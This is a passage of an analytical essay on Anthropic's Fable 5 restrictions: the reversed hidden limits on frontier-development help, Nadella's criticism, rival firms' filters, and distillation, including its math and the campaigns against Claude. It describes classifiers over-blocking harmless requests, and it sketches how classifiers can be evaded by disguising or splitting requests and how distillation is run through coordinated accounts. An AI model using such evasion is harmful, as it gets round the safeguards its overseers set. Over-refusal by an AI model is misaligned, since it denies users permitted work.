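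Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group fast.ai, offered the most developed argument. If the aim is to slow down AI progress, he wrote, the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research and should let everyone else use it. The frontier would then stay where it was, by definition, and power would be less concentrated. Anthropic had instead kept the best model for its own research and weakened it for others. Howard added that he didn't want a slowdown himself and was pointing out what he thought Anthropic's position implied.

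His proposal wouldn't work as he describes it, because other companies could use the best model to build a better one and the frontier would advance anyway. But he is right that concern about the overall pace of progress can't by itself justify a rule that exempts Anthropic, because Anthropic's own research adds to that pace. The justification also has to assume that progress at Anthropic is safer than progress elsewhere. Anthropic clearly believes this, and it may be true in comparison with some competitors, but a competitor has no particular reason to accept it.

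Two details support the suspicion of a commercial motive. One section of the system card refers to the original measures as "competitive use safeguards", and the limits apply to outside developers whatever precautions they take. Anthropic has verification programmes for security and life-science organisations, but its support pages describe no equivalent for careful AI developers. A company concerned only about reckless rivals might have created one, although verifying another lab's safeguards would be hard and few labs would welcome the inspection.

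According to the commentary, Anthropic probably had both motives, and either would be legitimate, since a company may reasonably refuse to let rivals use its best product to catch up with it. This is a fair defence of having limits but not of hiding them, which the commentary calls a serious mistake. Accepting this defence also means giving up the claim that the policy was purely about safety.

### The reversal

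Anthropic changed course on Wednesday, June 10, one day after the launch, telling WIRED and Fortune that it would make the limits visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's admission: "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right." Anthropic's developer account published a longer post that night in California, when it was already June 11 in Europe.

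From that week, flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8, and users would see each time this happened. Developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal, and Anthropic promised to add optional automatic fallback within days. It also gave users ways to report mistakes, including a feedback command in Claude Code and an appeal form for API requests. On June 11 it rewrote the relevant parts of the system card and recorded the change in a changelog.

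Anthropic warned that users would now see more false positives, explaining that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it.

Suppose an engineer at a rival lab wants help splitting a training run across 10,000 chips. If a notice appears whenever the limits apply, the engineer can describe the job as a climate simulation, or break it into innocent-looking questions, and keep trying until the notice stops appearing. Anthropic then has to block the disguised requests too, which also blocks some real climate researchers. If the limits are hidden, the engineer gets a plausible answer every time and may need to run expensive tests to find out which answers are good. Anthropic then has less evasion to worry about, so it can aim the classifier at the obvious cases and avoid restricting climate researchers.

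The argument is sound, but secrecy is of limited use against the developers Anthropic was most worried about. A well-funded lab would know to check for the limits because Anthropic had disclosed that they existed. It could ask Fable 5 questions to which it already knew the best answers and look for a drop in quality. Hidden limits would mostly have stopped people with fewer resources or less patience, while leaving honest users unable to tell when the limits applied to them.

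The reversal answered some objections better than others. Users and evaluators could now see when a limit had taken effect. Companies near the boundary would know when they crossed it, but would probably cross it more often. The change did not address Howard's objection, because Anthropic could still use the full model for its own research. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals entirely. One user, whose complaint frb reproduced, disliked the visible version too: "If I wanted an answer from Opus, I'd ask OPUS."

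### What remained when Nadella spoke

The hidden limits lasted roughly two days. The government's June 12 order then took Fable 5 offline until July 1, so most people first encountered the model-building limits in their visible form. The secrecy had ended nearly five weeks before Nadella addressed the Copilot engineers on July 15. If he was reacting to the discovery that Fable 5 quietly weakens its answers, as EMARKETER reported, he was complaining about a practice that Anthropic had already abandoned.

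The restriction remained, but by July 15 it used the same visible fallback as the cybersecurity and biology safeguards. In June, Constellation Research quoted Anthropic's promise, on its support page, to label the response with the model that had answered.

Some people at Microsoft may well have run into these limits, since the company trains its own models. The Copilot engineers are less likely to have done so if they were mostly building products on existing models. Even if the switch to visible limits had multiplied Anthropic's original estimate by ten, the limits would have affected only 3 requests in 1,000. They can therefore explain very little of a complaint about refusals "for any random thing", unless Nadella's audience spent much of its time on frontier training systems.

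### The limits since then

Anthropic has kept the limits for later models. By autumn 2026, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers Fable 5.1, listed "a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks" among the requests that may fall back to another model. Its examples were distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design and the development of kernels (small programs that make a chip carry out basic operations efficiently) for certain non-standard chips. It doesn't mention pretraining pipelines, which the system card gave as an example, but both lists only give examples, so Anthropic may still restrict them.

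According to the page, a user can also trigger a block without asking anything suspicious, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A company that keeps its training code next to the rest of its software could trigger a block while asking about something else.

Users can also be charged for requests that are blocked by mistake. Anthropic charges for a request if its model-building, biology or distillation classifiers stop it before Fable produces any output, but not if its cybersecurity classifiers do. Anthropic says that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that these three categories had its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. It predicted additional false positives in June but gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many there were or how many remain.

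The limits now extend beyond Fable. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the newer Opus 5.5 has similar classifiers for a small set of tasks and passes flagged requests to Opus 5, which has no such classifiers. A developer can therefore ask Opus 5 about the same training system without triggering a fallback, but the terms of service still forbid using the answer to build a competing model. Anthropic appears to be limiting its strongest models' help with this work, not banning the subject altogether.

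### Engineering help and distillation

The limits on model building are easy to confuse with the ban on distillation because both make it harder for a competitor to use Claude. The reversal Anthropic announced in June was about frontier model development, but WinBuzzer (2026) mistakenly reported that "suspected model-distillation requests" would now fall back visibly. The safeguards against distillation attempts had been visible from the start, and the original system card contrasted them with the hidden limits.

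The two rules cover different uses of Fable 5. If an engineer asks it to design the network that connects 10,000 training chips, the request may trigger a fallback even if nobody trains a model on the answer. By contrast, a company that asked Fable 5 for a million replies to customer complaints and used them to train a competing model would be distilling it, even though none of the replies mentioned AI and the company never asked for engineering help.

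Anthropic also enforces the two rules differently. On Opus 5.5, a flagged question about frontier development goes to a weaker model. An attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning, which Anthropic treats as distillation, gets no answer from any model. The difference makes sense because a weaker model gives a rival less engineering help, but the rival could still train on its reasoning. Classifiers can catch only some distillation, however. When the prompts are ordinary questions, a single request may give no sign of how the customer will use the answer, so Anthropic has to rely on its contract and on patterns across many requests.

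## Whether a creation tool should refuse requests

When Nadella called Fable "editorially controlled", he spoke only a few sentences and didn't spell out an argument. Reconstructed from those sentences, his reasoning might run as follows:

1. Fable 5 is a creation tool.
2. Creation tools don't judge what their users make.
3. Fable 5 does judge what its users make, and does so arbitrarily.
4. Therefore, Fable 5's controls make no sense.

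This may be more than Nadella meant. He asked the engineers when they had last had such a tool, but a new kind of tool may need controls that older ones didn't. To support his conclusion, he would need a reason why toolmakers should leave these decisions to users, and that reason would have to apply to Fable 5.

### What a model adds that a word processor doesn't

One plausible reason is that most creation tools contribute very little to what people make with them. Someone who writes a poisoner's manual in Microsoft Word must already know about poisons. Word corrects the spelling and sets the margins, and if Microsoft blocked the document, the author could finish it in another program or by hand. Supervising what people write would take away a lot of their privacy and freedom and make almost nobody safer.

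Someone who asks an AI model for the same manual doesn't need to know anything about poisons, because the model supplies the knowledge. When it works as an agent, it also does much of the labour. At launch, Anthropic relayed a report from the payments company Stripe that Fable 5 had updated a 50-million-line codebase in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5, given protein-design software but no human help, matched or beat skilled people at designing candidate drugs. Word processors can't do such work, so the usual reason for leaving users alone doesn't apply to Fable's most powerful uses.

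A hired expert is a better comparison for those uses. A freelance chemist may turn down a job that looks like weapons work, and few people would call that editorial control. But a chemist with doubts can ask what the job is for and take it if the answer makes sense. A classifier relies mostly on the text, and an attacker can type a reassuring explanation as easily as a vaccine researcher can, so an explanation can't count for much.

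The comparison to libraries and search engines is harder for Anthropic to answer, because they also supply knowledge and most people don't want librarians to vet their reading. Whether Fable 5 is more like a library or a hired chemist depends on how much its response to a request adds to what the person could get elsewhere. It resembles a word processor when someone asks it to tighten a paragraph, and a specialist when someone asks it to turn a browser crash into a working attack.

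By that standard, Anthropic has supplied a good example for Nadella's side. The report that led to the June suspension came from Amazon researchers, who got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the demonstration, even the older and much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Fable 5 had therefore added nothing that an attacker couldn't easily get from another model, yet the July classifier blocks the researchers' technique. Anthropic can defend that block as part of its safety margin, but not on the grounds that the blocked answers were especially dangerous.

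### Tools that already restrict their users

Some creation tools restrict what people make. Since 2003, Adobe's image editor Photoshop has included software from a group of central banks that recognises many banknotes and stops users from processing scans of them. Many colour photocopiers have similar checks. Photoshop is clearly a creation tool, and it has this restriction even though it doesn't supply expertise about counterfeiting.

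Fable's biology safeguards more closely resemble the screening done by companies that make DNA to order. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, compare each ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. If an order matches, staff investigate and may ask what the DNA is for. A legitimate laboratory can then usually get its DNA, after a delay. Screening is far from universal, but scientists rarely complain that it stifles creativity.

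These precedents show that a toolmaker can be justified in restricting its users, but they give less support to the way Anthropic did it. The banknote check covers one kind of object, and a designer could work for decades without triggering it. DNA screening covers more, but a person can review a doubtful order and approve it. When Fable 5 blocked a request, the user could not get a person to review it before the work had to continue.

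Nadella's argument would have been stronger if he had said that creation tools usually restrict people narrowly and predictably. Fable 5 did badly by that standard in July 2026.

### Which refusals are "editorial"

A user may get much the same notice for three different reasons. If someone asks Fable 5 to chain several browser flaws into an attack, a rule against serious harm blocks the request. If someone asks how to split the training of a language model across 10,000 chips, a rule that limits help to rival AI developers blocks it. If someone asks why a program crashes on long inputs, the classifier may block the question even though Anthropic has no objection to debugging.

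An editor decides what to publish by judging whether a piece is true, well made, in good taste or suited to its readers. Anthropic blocks requests for exploits because of what somebody could do with the code, regardless of its quality, so the rule against building attacks involves no such judgement. If every rule about content counted as "editorial", the word would also cover Photoshop's banknote check, and calling a rule editorial would not be much of a criticism.

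The word doesn't fit the limits on model building any better, though they are open to a different criticism. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert called the cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating, but thought Anthropic was within its power to impose them and was being intellectually consistent. He objected to the limits on AI research because they looked like a way to entrench the company's lead. If Nadella had this complaint about competition in mind, "editorially controlled" was an odd way to express it.

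Nobody at Anthropic has judged the engineer's request about the crashing program and found it objectionable. But Anthropic deliberately stops some requests that it thinks are probably harmless, so not every such block is an accident. The engineer's request was blocked because of a decision about risk that has nothing to do with the merits of the program.

Nadella's two adjectives therefore don't fit the same blocks well. The blocks that seem most "random" are the least editorial, because they come from a classifier that errs toward blocking, not from anyone's opinion of the work. If he was mainly annoyed about those, he doesn't object to limits as such. But if he objects to Anthropic setting any limits at all, he would also have to object to much of what Microsoft does.

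### Microsoft's own restrictions

Microsoft screens how customers use the AI models it sells on Azure. According to its Foundry documentation, classifiers check both the prompt and the answer for hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence. If either exceeds the threshold, the system blocks the request and returns an error that names the category. Microsoft's default is therefore to refuse outright, whereas Anthropic's own apps would usually offer an answer from another model.

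Microsoft's rules also cover matters of taste. The April 2025 version of its code of conduct for business AI services prohibits erotic content and anything that "describes, features, or promotes graphic violence or gore". Read literally, this would rule out many crime novels. Microsoft also reserves the right to limit answers on particular topics, such as opinions on current events, "even if not prohibited by this Code of Conduct". A rule about which opinions a model may offer is much closer to editing than a rule about exploits is.

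According to *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), an analysis by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, the code has applied since June to every model that customers deploy through Foundry, including other companies' models. A novelist who uses Fable 5 through Foundry has to follow Microsoft's rules as well as Anthropic's.

The workplace version of Copilot also blocks harmful material, using Azure's content filtering, according to Microsoft documentation reproduced in *Protecting customers with AI Guardrails in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (kurtsh, 2025). On Microsoft's consumer services, the rules in its *Policies* apply to prohibited content whether a person or a generative AI application made it.

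Microsoft gives its business customers more control than Anthropic gives users of Fable 5. Any Azure customer can change the severity at which the filters act, so a company that publishes war reporting can let through more violence than a homework app would. Fable 5 has no equivalent setting for cybersecurity or biology. But Azure customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters partly or fully off, and Microsoft accepts applications only from customers and partners that one of its account teams manages or that belong to an eligible programme.

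In *Azure OpenAI API*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Bell (2026) wrote that his startup had relaxed the filters as far as it could and that Azure still blocked a prompt in which he could find nothing high-risk. He removed every passage that anyone might misconstrue, and Azure blocked the prompt again. Microsoft then turned down his request for modified filters, citing "Unmanaged" as the reason, and added that it wasn't accepting applications to become a managed customer. Microsoft had already posted the same restriction in December 2025. Bell didn't publish the prompt, so nobody else can check whether the filter was wrong, but Microsoft's troubleshooting guide treats blocks on legitimate content as a known problem. In Microsoft Q&A (2026), a forum moderator advised another developer to seek modified filters to avoid false positives.

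Nadella can criticize the blocks his engineers most likely met without being a hypocrite. Azure's list of content risks has no category for cybersecurity or biology, so its filters may well not block an ordinary debugging question. He could consistently hold that filters should exist, that customers should be able to adjust them, and that Fable 5 blocks too much, but not that a creation tool should never judge what its users make.

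Microsoft's rules for its own most capable models are even harder to reconcile with such a principle. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) rates these models as low, medium, high or critical risk in several areas, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model is high-risk if it would meaningfully help someone of low to medium skill carry out highly destructive cyberattacks, for example by discovering new chains of exploits. Microsoft may release such a model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to medium or low. The listed safeguards include "harm refusal", which means making the model withhold dangerous information, and giving trusted users access first. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it can't reduce the risk enough.

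Mythos 5 built working exploits in most of Anthropic's Firefox trials. Microsoft's framework uses a somewhat different test, based on real attacks by people with limited skills, but a model this good at exploits would very probably reach at least the high level. If Microsoft had built Fable 5, its own policy would have required it to make the model refuse some requests or to reduce the danger in another way. The framework doesn't determine how many harmless requests Microsoft would have blocked in the process.

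Microsoft's sales material also described Fable 5's restrictions more favorably than its chief executive did. When it added the model to Foundry in June, Microsoft told customers that Anthropic had limited what the public version would do in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and presented the result as "a clearer safety posture" for businesses. Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Adds Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Model to Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reported that the model had also arrived in Copilot as a preview. A company can sell a product and still wish it were better, but Microsoft had recognized that some of its customers might want the restrictions.

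### OpenAI and Google

Anthropic was not the first large developer to send suspicious requests to a weaker model. When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it warned that requests that looked like risky cybersecurity work might go to the less capable GPT-5.2. Security professionals could verify their identity to get fuller access. Since 2025, OpenAI has used a two-step check for biology, in which a fast classifier identifies conversations on the subject and a second model decides whether to block the answer.

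Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework takes a similar approach to Microsoft's. It defines dangerous levels of capability in cybersecurity and in biological and other weapons, and it calls for extra safeguards when a model reaches them. Customers can learn from it when Google would restrict a model, but they can learn little about how often Gemini, Google's family of models, refuses a request from a student or a programmer.

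Restricting these two subjects is therefore normal among the leading developers, but Anthropic's settings may not have been. To find out, someone would have to send the same harmless prompts to each company's best model in the same week and count how many each one blocked. A low count wouldn't necessarily mean that a model's maker was more sensible, because a weaker model needs fewer safeguards.

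OpenAI's customers faced a cruder restriction that summer. Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*, reported that US officials had pressed OpenAI to hold back the public release of its GPT-5.6 models, so at first only partners vetted by the government could use them. OpenAI planned to release them to the public on July 9, six days before Nadella's remarks. People outside the vetted group encountered no false positives while they waited because they could not use the models at all.

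### Building on a tool that may refuse

Nadella was talking to people who build products, and his complaint is most persuasive from their point of view. Suppose a company sells an assistant that runs on Fable 5 and reviews the code of 1,000 customers every night. If one review in 200 triggers a classifier, five customers get a weaker review or none. They may be different customers each night, and the company can't predict which ones to warn. Even at this low rate, it has to design, test and explain a fallback for all 1,000.

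Testing once isn't enough, because Anthropic changed the boundary in July and again in August. Both changes may have been sensible, but a developer could hardly have planned for them.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made a related complaint about the US government in his interview with Nolan: "Without rules, businesses can't plan." A developer could make a similar complaint about Anthropic, which names the subjects its classifiers cover but can't give customers a simple rule for predicting whether a particular prompt will trigger one. But Smith also thought the government had been right to act on the cybersecurity risk it saw in Fable, and the stricter July classifier was part of Anthropic's response to that action. Smith had therefore approved of an intervention whose effects Nadella may have been complaining about six days later.

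A restriction also matters more when only a few companies set the rules, because users have fewer alternatives. If a thousand companies each decided which biology questions were too risky, they would make different mistakes, and a student turned away by one could try another. When they all build on the same model, one bad setting affects all their products. Nadella's criticism of the restrictions is therefore connected to his complaint at the same meeting that only two companies might own the world's AI capability.

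Developers who ran into Fable 5's restrictions had some alternatives. Opus 5, Anthropic's next model down, lets people scan source code for vulnerabilities and doesn't divert biology questions, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Microsoft itself offers thousands of other models. A developer who could manage with a slightly weaker model could therefore avoid most of the blocks, but one who needed the strongest model had much less choice.

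### Harm to people outside the contract

Anthropic's best reply is that its customers aren't the only people at risk. If a model helps someone break into a hospital's network, the patients suffer, though they had no say in Anthropic's contract with the customer. A customer can accept a risk to its own business, but not on the patients' behalf. So even if every paying user of Fable 5 wanted looser safeguards, that wouldn't settle how strict the safeguards should be.

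Anthropic's caution also works against its commercial interest, because it annoys the customers it blocks. This is some evidence that the company believes in the danger. The evidence is weaker for July, when Anthropic had just got its model back after a government ban, and it hardly applies to the limits on model building, where caution also helps Anthropic commercially.

Anthropic also defends the broad biology block on the grounds that the alternative was a later release. With the block, a biologist's questions went to Opus 4.8 in June, while a programmer mostly got Fable 5. If Anthropic had delayed the release, both would have been using Opus. The programmer gains a lot from the early release, and the biologist loses little unless she pays the higher price for Fable or loses work when the model switches halfway through a task.

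This is a good defence of a temporary block, but it gets weaker the longer the block lasts. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says that Fable models will continue to block questions about professional biology and drug development. Anthropic can't justify that by the rush to launch in June. It has to show that answering these questions for anyone who asks would be too dangerous, and that scientists can get the help another way.

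### Approved access for professionals

A classifier can't distinguish a vaccine laboratory from a terrorist based only on a question about growing a virus. Checking who is asking provides some of the missing information, so a company can answer the laboratory without answering everyone. Loosening the classifier would help both the laboratory and the terrorist. Of all the ways to reduce mistaken blocks, checking who is asking is the closest to what DNA companies already do.

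At launch, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to cyber defenders and promised selected biologists a version that would answer biology questions but keep the cybersecurity blocks. Matching access to profession is sensible because a vaccine researcher rarely needs to write exploits. By autumn, security teams could also apply for advanced cybersecurity help from cheaper models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

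Biologists got access more slowly. Their scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, was still invite-only when IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, described it after the September release of Fable 5.1. Anthropic says in its announcement for scientists that it is setting up access to Mythos-class models with the US government and has enrolled its first participants. A programme like this does little to answer the complaint that Fable blocks legitimate work until it admits most of the people with a good reason to join.

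Vetting also favours organisations that are easy to vet. A student, an amateur who finds software flaws at weekends or a two-person startup may have as good a purpose as a large drug company, but without its lawyers, safety office and known address, they may have no simple way to prove it. Microsoft, for example, turned Bell's startup away because of its customer status. An approval scheme that accepts few new applicants can leave honest people no better off.

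Approval doesn't remove the need for supervision, either. A vetted employee can turn malicious, and a thief can steal an approved account. Anthropic keeps traffic from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests. It says the records also help it find and reduce false positives. Microsoft had restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 in June because of this policy. A customer may reasonably dislike both the blocks and the record-keeping, but a developer that gives up one will probably want more of the other.

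A company can also limit what a tool does instead of who can use it. In July, Microsoft released a small model for finding, checking and patching vulnerabilities. The *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) describes the model as part of Microsoft's own scanning system. A product that takes in a customer's code and returns a repaired version doesn't have to give the customer a general ability to attack other people's software.

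Neither approach fits Copilot well. Anthropic could vet Microsoft, but Microsoft would pass the model's answers on to millions of office workers whom nobody had vetted. If it gave all of them the unrestricted version, the vetting would achieve nothing. To prevent that, Microsoft would have to check its users or install classifiers, and its own engineers would then decide which harmless requests to block.

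## What distillation is and why Anthropic forbids it

Nadella's complaint about "restrictive terms on distillation" covers very different activities. A company distills Claude when it uses Claude's answers to train a small program that sorts customer emails, which Anthropic allows, or to build a rival chatbot, which Anthropic forbids.

### How a small model learns from a large one

Distillation began as a way for developers to make their own models cheaper to run. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) showed how to train a small model to imitate a large one that cost too much to offer to many users. Researchers now call the large model the teacher and the small one the student.

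The student learns partly from the probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers. In an example from the paper, a model that recognises pictures gives a photo of a BMW a very small chance of being a garbage truck, but a much smaller chance of being a carrot. An ordinary training label contains only the right answer, "BMW", so a student trained only on labels would miss what the teacher has learned about which things look alike.

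Suppose the teacher gives the photo a raw score, or logit, of 4 for BMW, 2 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

Here *zᵢ* is the score for option *i*, and *T* is a setting called the temperature. At the normal temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At a temperature of 2, they are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order stays the same, but the wrong answers now have high enough probabilities to influence the student.

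The student computes its own probabilities for the same photo at the same temperature. Training then adjusts it to reduce a quantity called the loss:

*L* = −*w T*² Σᵢ *pᵢ* log *qᵢ* − (1 − *w*) log *r*

The *pᵢ* are the teacher's softened probabilities and the *qᵢ* are the student's, so the sum pushes the student to match the teacher. The number *r* is the probability the student gives the correct label at temperature 1. The weight *w* sets the balance between imitating the teacher and getting the label right, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results by favouring imitation. The factor *T*² offsets the teacher's weaker influence on the student at higher temperatures.

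Suppose a student swaps the scores for garbage truck and carrot. Judged only by the label "BMW", it does as well as a perfect copy of the teacher, because both give BMW the same probability. But at temperature 2 the sum (with its minus sign, and before the weighting) is about 1.0 for this student and 0.8 for the perfect copy, so training corrects the mistake.

The researchers tried this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its tendency to guess 3 too rarely, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that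 the large network assigned to images of other digits.

### Copying from text alone

A customer of Fable 5 can't do this directly. Anthropic keeps the model on its own servers, and customers receive text without the probabilities behind it. What they can do is collect the answers and fine-tune another model on them, which means continuing that model's training on a chosen set of examples. If *x* is a prompt and the teacher's answer consists of the tokens (words or pieces of words) *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the loss is:

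*L* = −Σ log *q*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ₋₁*)

The sum runs over every token of every answer. Each *q* is the probability the student assigns to the token the teacher wrote, given the prompt and the answer so far. The student reduces its loss by making the teacher's text more likely.

Text contains much less information than probabilities do. If the teacher chooses its next word with probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, one answer shows only the chosen word, and estimating all three numbers would take hundreds of answers to the same prompt. In practice, a copier sends many different prompts, and the student learns the patterns across them. This is partly why copying a model's general ability takes so many answers.

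### What Anthropic's terms forbid

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to companies and developers that use Claude through the API. Under section D.4, a customer may not use Claude to develop a rival product or to train "competing AI models" without Anthropic's express approval. Customers also may not "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services", or help anyone else do any of this.

| Use of a model's answers | Position under Anthropic's terms |
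|---|---|
| A company trains a cheaper model for its own narrow task | Allowed, if the model doesn't compete with Claude |
| A rival trains a general-purpose model on Claude's answers | Forbidden without Anthropic's approval |
| A developer distils its own models | Unaffected, because the terms only cover customers' use of Claude |
| Someone evaluates or studies Claude's answers | Generally allowed, but reverse engineering is not |

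Under Anthropic's support article *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, customers may use Claude's outputs to train tools for sentiment analysis, summarisation or search, among other things, but not general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended text generation. The article's list of prohibited uses also includes "Using Outputs as training targets for models", which, read literally, would rule out the permitted sentiment tool, because a tool that learns from Claude's labels uses them as targets. It is more sensible to read this in line with the contract, where the ban depends on whether the product competes with Anthropic's.

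The meaning of "competing" is open to argument. A bank that trains a model on Claude's answers to handle its own customers' questions probably isn't competing with Anthropic. If it then sells the model to other banks, it is offering something they might otherwise have bought from Anthropic. Research is also a grey area, because a rival might study Claude's answers to decide what to improve in its own model.

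Customers own the answers they get, but a contract can limit what people do with their own property, and Anthropic's restricts which models customers can train on those answers. The same terms also bar Anthropic from training models on business customers' prompts and answers.

### The accusations of February and June

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude's abilities in breach of its terms and regional restrictions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the number of exchanges each company had with Claude. Anthropic made its accusation against Alibaba in June, in the letter to Senators Scott and Warren. Freifeld (2026) reported the letter's figures for Reuters in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

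| Developer | Accused in | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---:|---|
| DeepSeek | February | over 150,000 | about 24,000 across all three February campaigns |
| Moonshot AI | February | over 3.4 million | included above |
| MiniMax | February | over 13 million | included above |
| Alibaba | June | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the labs got around this through resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace any account Anthropic bans. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers.

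Anthropic said it had identified each lab with "high confidence" from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and the infrastructure behind them. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched the Moonshot requests to the public profiles of senior staff. The MiniMax campaign was still running when Anthropic discovered it. After Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

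The labs' requests also looked designed to produce training data. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade other answers against set criteria. A developer can use such grades to reward its own model during training. DeepSeek also asked for inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its model to avoid subjects that the Chinese authorities censor.

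The June letter described a campaign of 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts from April 22 to June 5. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily send. Anthropic could therefore hardly have caught the campaign by looking for individual accounts with extreme usage, and had to find accounts that were working together.

In the letter, Anthropic also called on Congress to restrict China's access to advanced computing power and to clarify antitrust rules so that American labs could share information about these attacks, according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). These requests gave Anthropic a reason to present the threat as large, though they don't make its accusation false.

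By September the list had grown to seven China-based labs, including Xiaomi, according to ThePrint's coverage of Anthropic's latest report on misuse of its models.

### Replies and doubts

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. China's Commerce Ministry replied on July 27, after American officials had threatened sanctions. It said the accusations had no factual or legal basis, reflected double standards and amounted to "AI hegemony", according to MLex's *China warns US against sanctions on Chinese AI companies over model distillation* (2026). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation was common in both countries.

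Those two positions are compatible, since a lab can distil its own models without copying anyone else's. But even if distillation is routine, the ministry's point about common practice doesn't answer the accusation of buying access through tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, which isn't routine. A more persuasive reply would have explained the requests that Anthropic traced to particular employees.

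Outsiders can't check that tracing because Anthropic has not published the underlying records. Its claim that somebody used large numbers of coordinated accounts to collect training data is still quite credible. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that OpenAI, Google and the US government have made similar accusations against Chinese companies. These accusations aren't fully independent, since the labs share information with each other and with the government.

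Anthropic's claim that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models is harder to establish. A count of exchanges shows how much a lab collected, but not how much its model improved. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treated this as the central question about the February accusations. DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, accounted for 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the total. A small set of well-chosen examples can be valuable, but that number seems unlikely to explain most of what a leading model can do.

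In July the White House accused Moonshot of copying Fable itself. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on July 16, after Fable 5 had been on sale for about 18 days, excluding the June suspension. That is enough time to collect Fable's answers and do some late fine-tuning, but not to build a model like Kimi K3 from scratch. Anthropic's September account is consistent with such limited copying. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, only one of the cases Anthropic described, a distillation case, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model.

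### How Anthropic's systems respond

At launch, Fable 5's distillation classifier sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8, as the cybersecurity and biology classifiers did. Someone trying to copy Fable 5 could still train on Opus 4.8's answers, but that model is weaker, and they could have obtained its answers anyway.

Distillation attempts are hard to recognise. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry group that Anthropic and Microsoft helped to found, warns that each of the common methods also has harmless uses. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any analyst might write that prompt, but when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, somebody is probably building a training set.

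Anthropic has since concentrated on protecting the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published on October 12, 2026, estimates that new measures have cut the data copiers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. A two-stage classifier now blocks attempts to extract the reasoning. Anthropic has also made it harder for copiers to recover the reasoning by altering a conversation's history or passing it to another model, and it lowers usage limits for accounts that keep trying.

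Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower" than before. The estimate doesn't cover finished answers, which Anthropic has to show to customers, so someone copying the model can still train on those.

These defences can also block honest customers. Anthropic says the classifier's false positive rate is below 0.1%, but that could still mean up to 1,000 blocks per million harmless requests. Blocks this rare are unlikely to be a large part of Nadella's complaint about refusals.

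### How much a copy gains

The case for the ban depends on how much ability a student model gains from its teacher. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reported results from Anthropic's own tests. A student trained on the full reasoning of Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, while a student trained only on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%.

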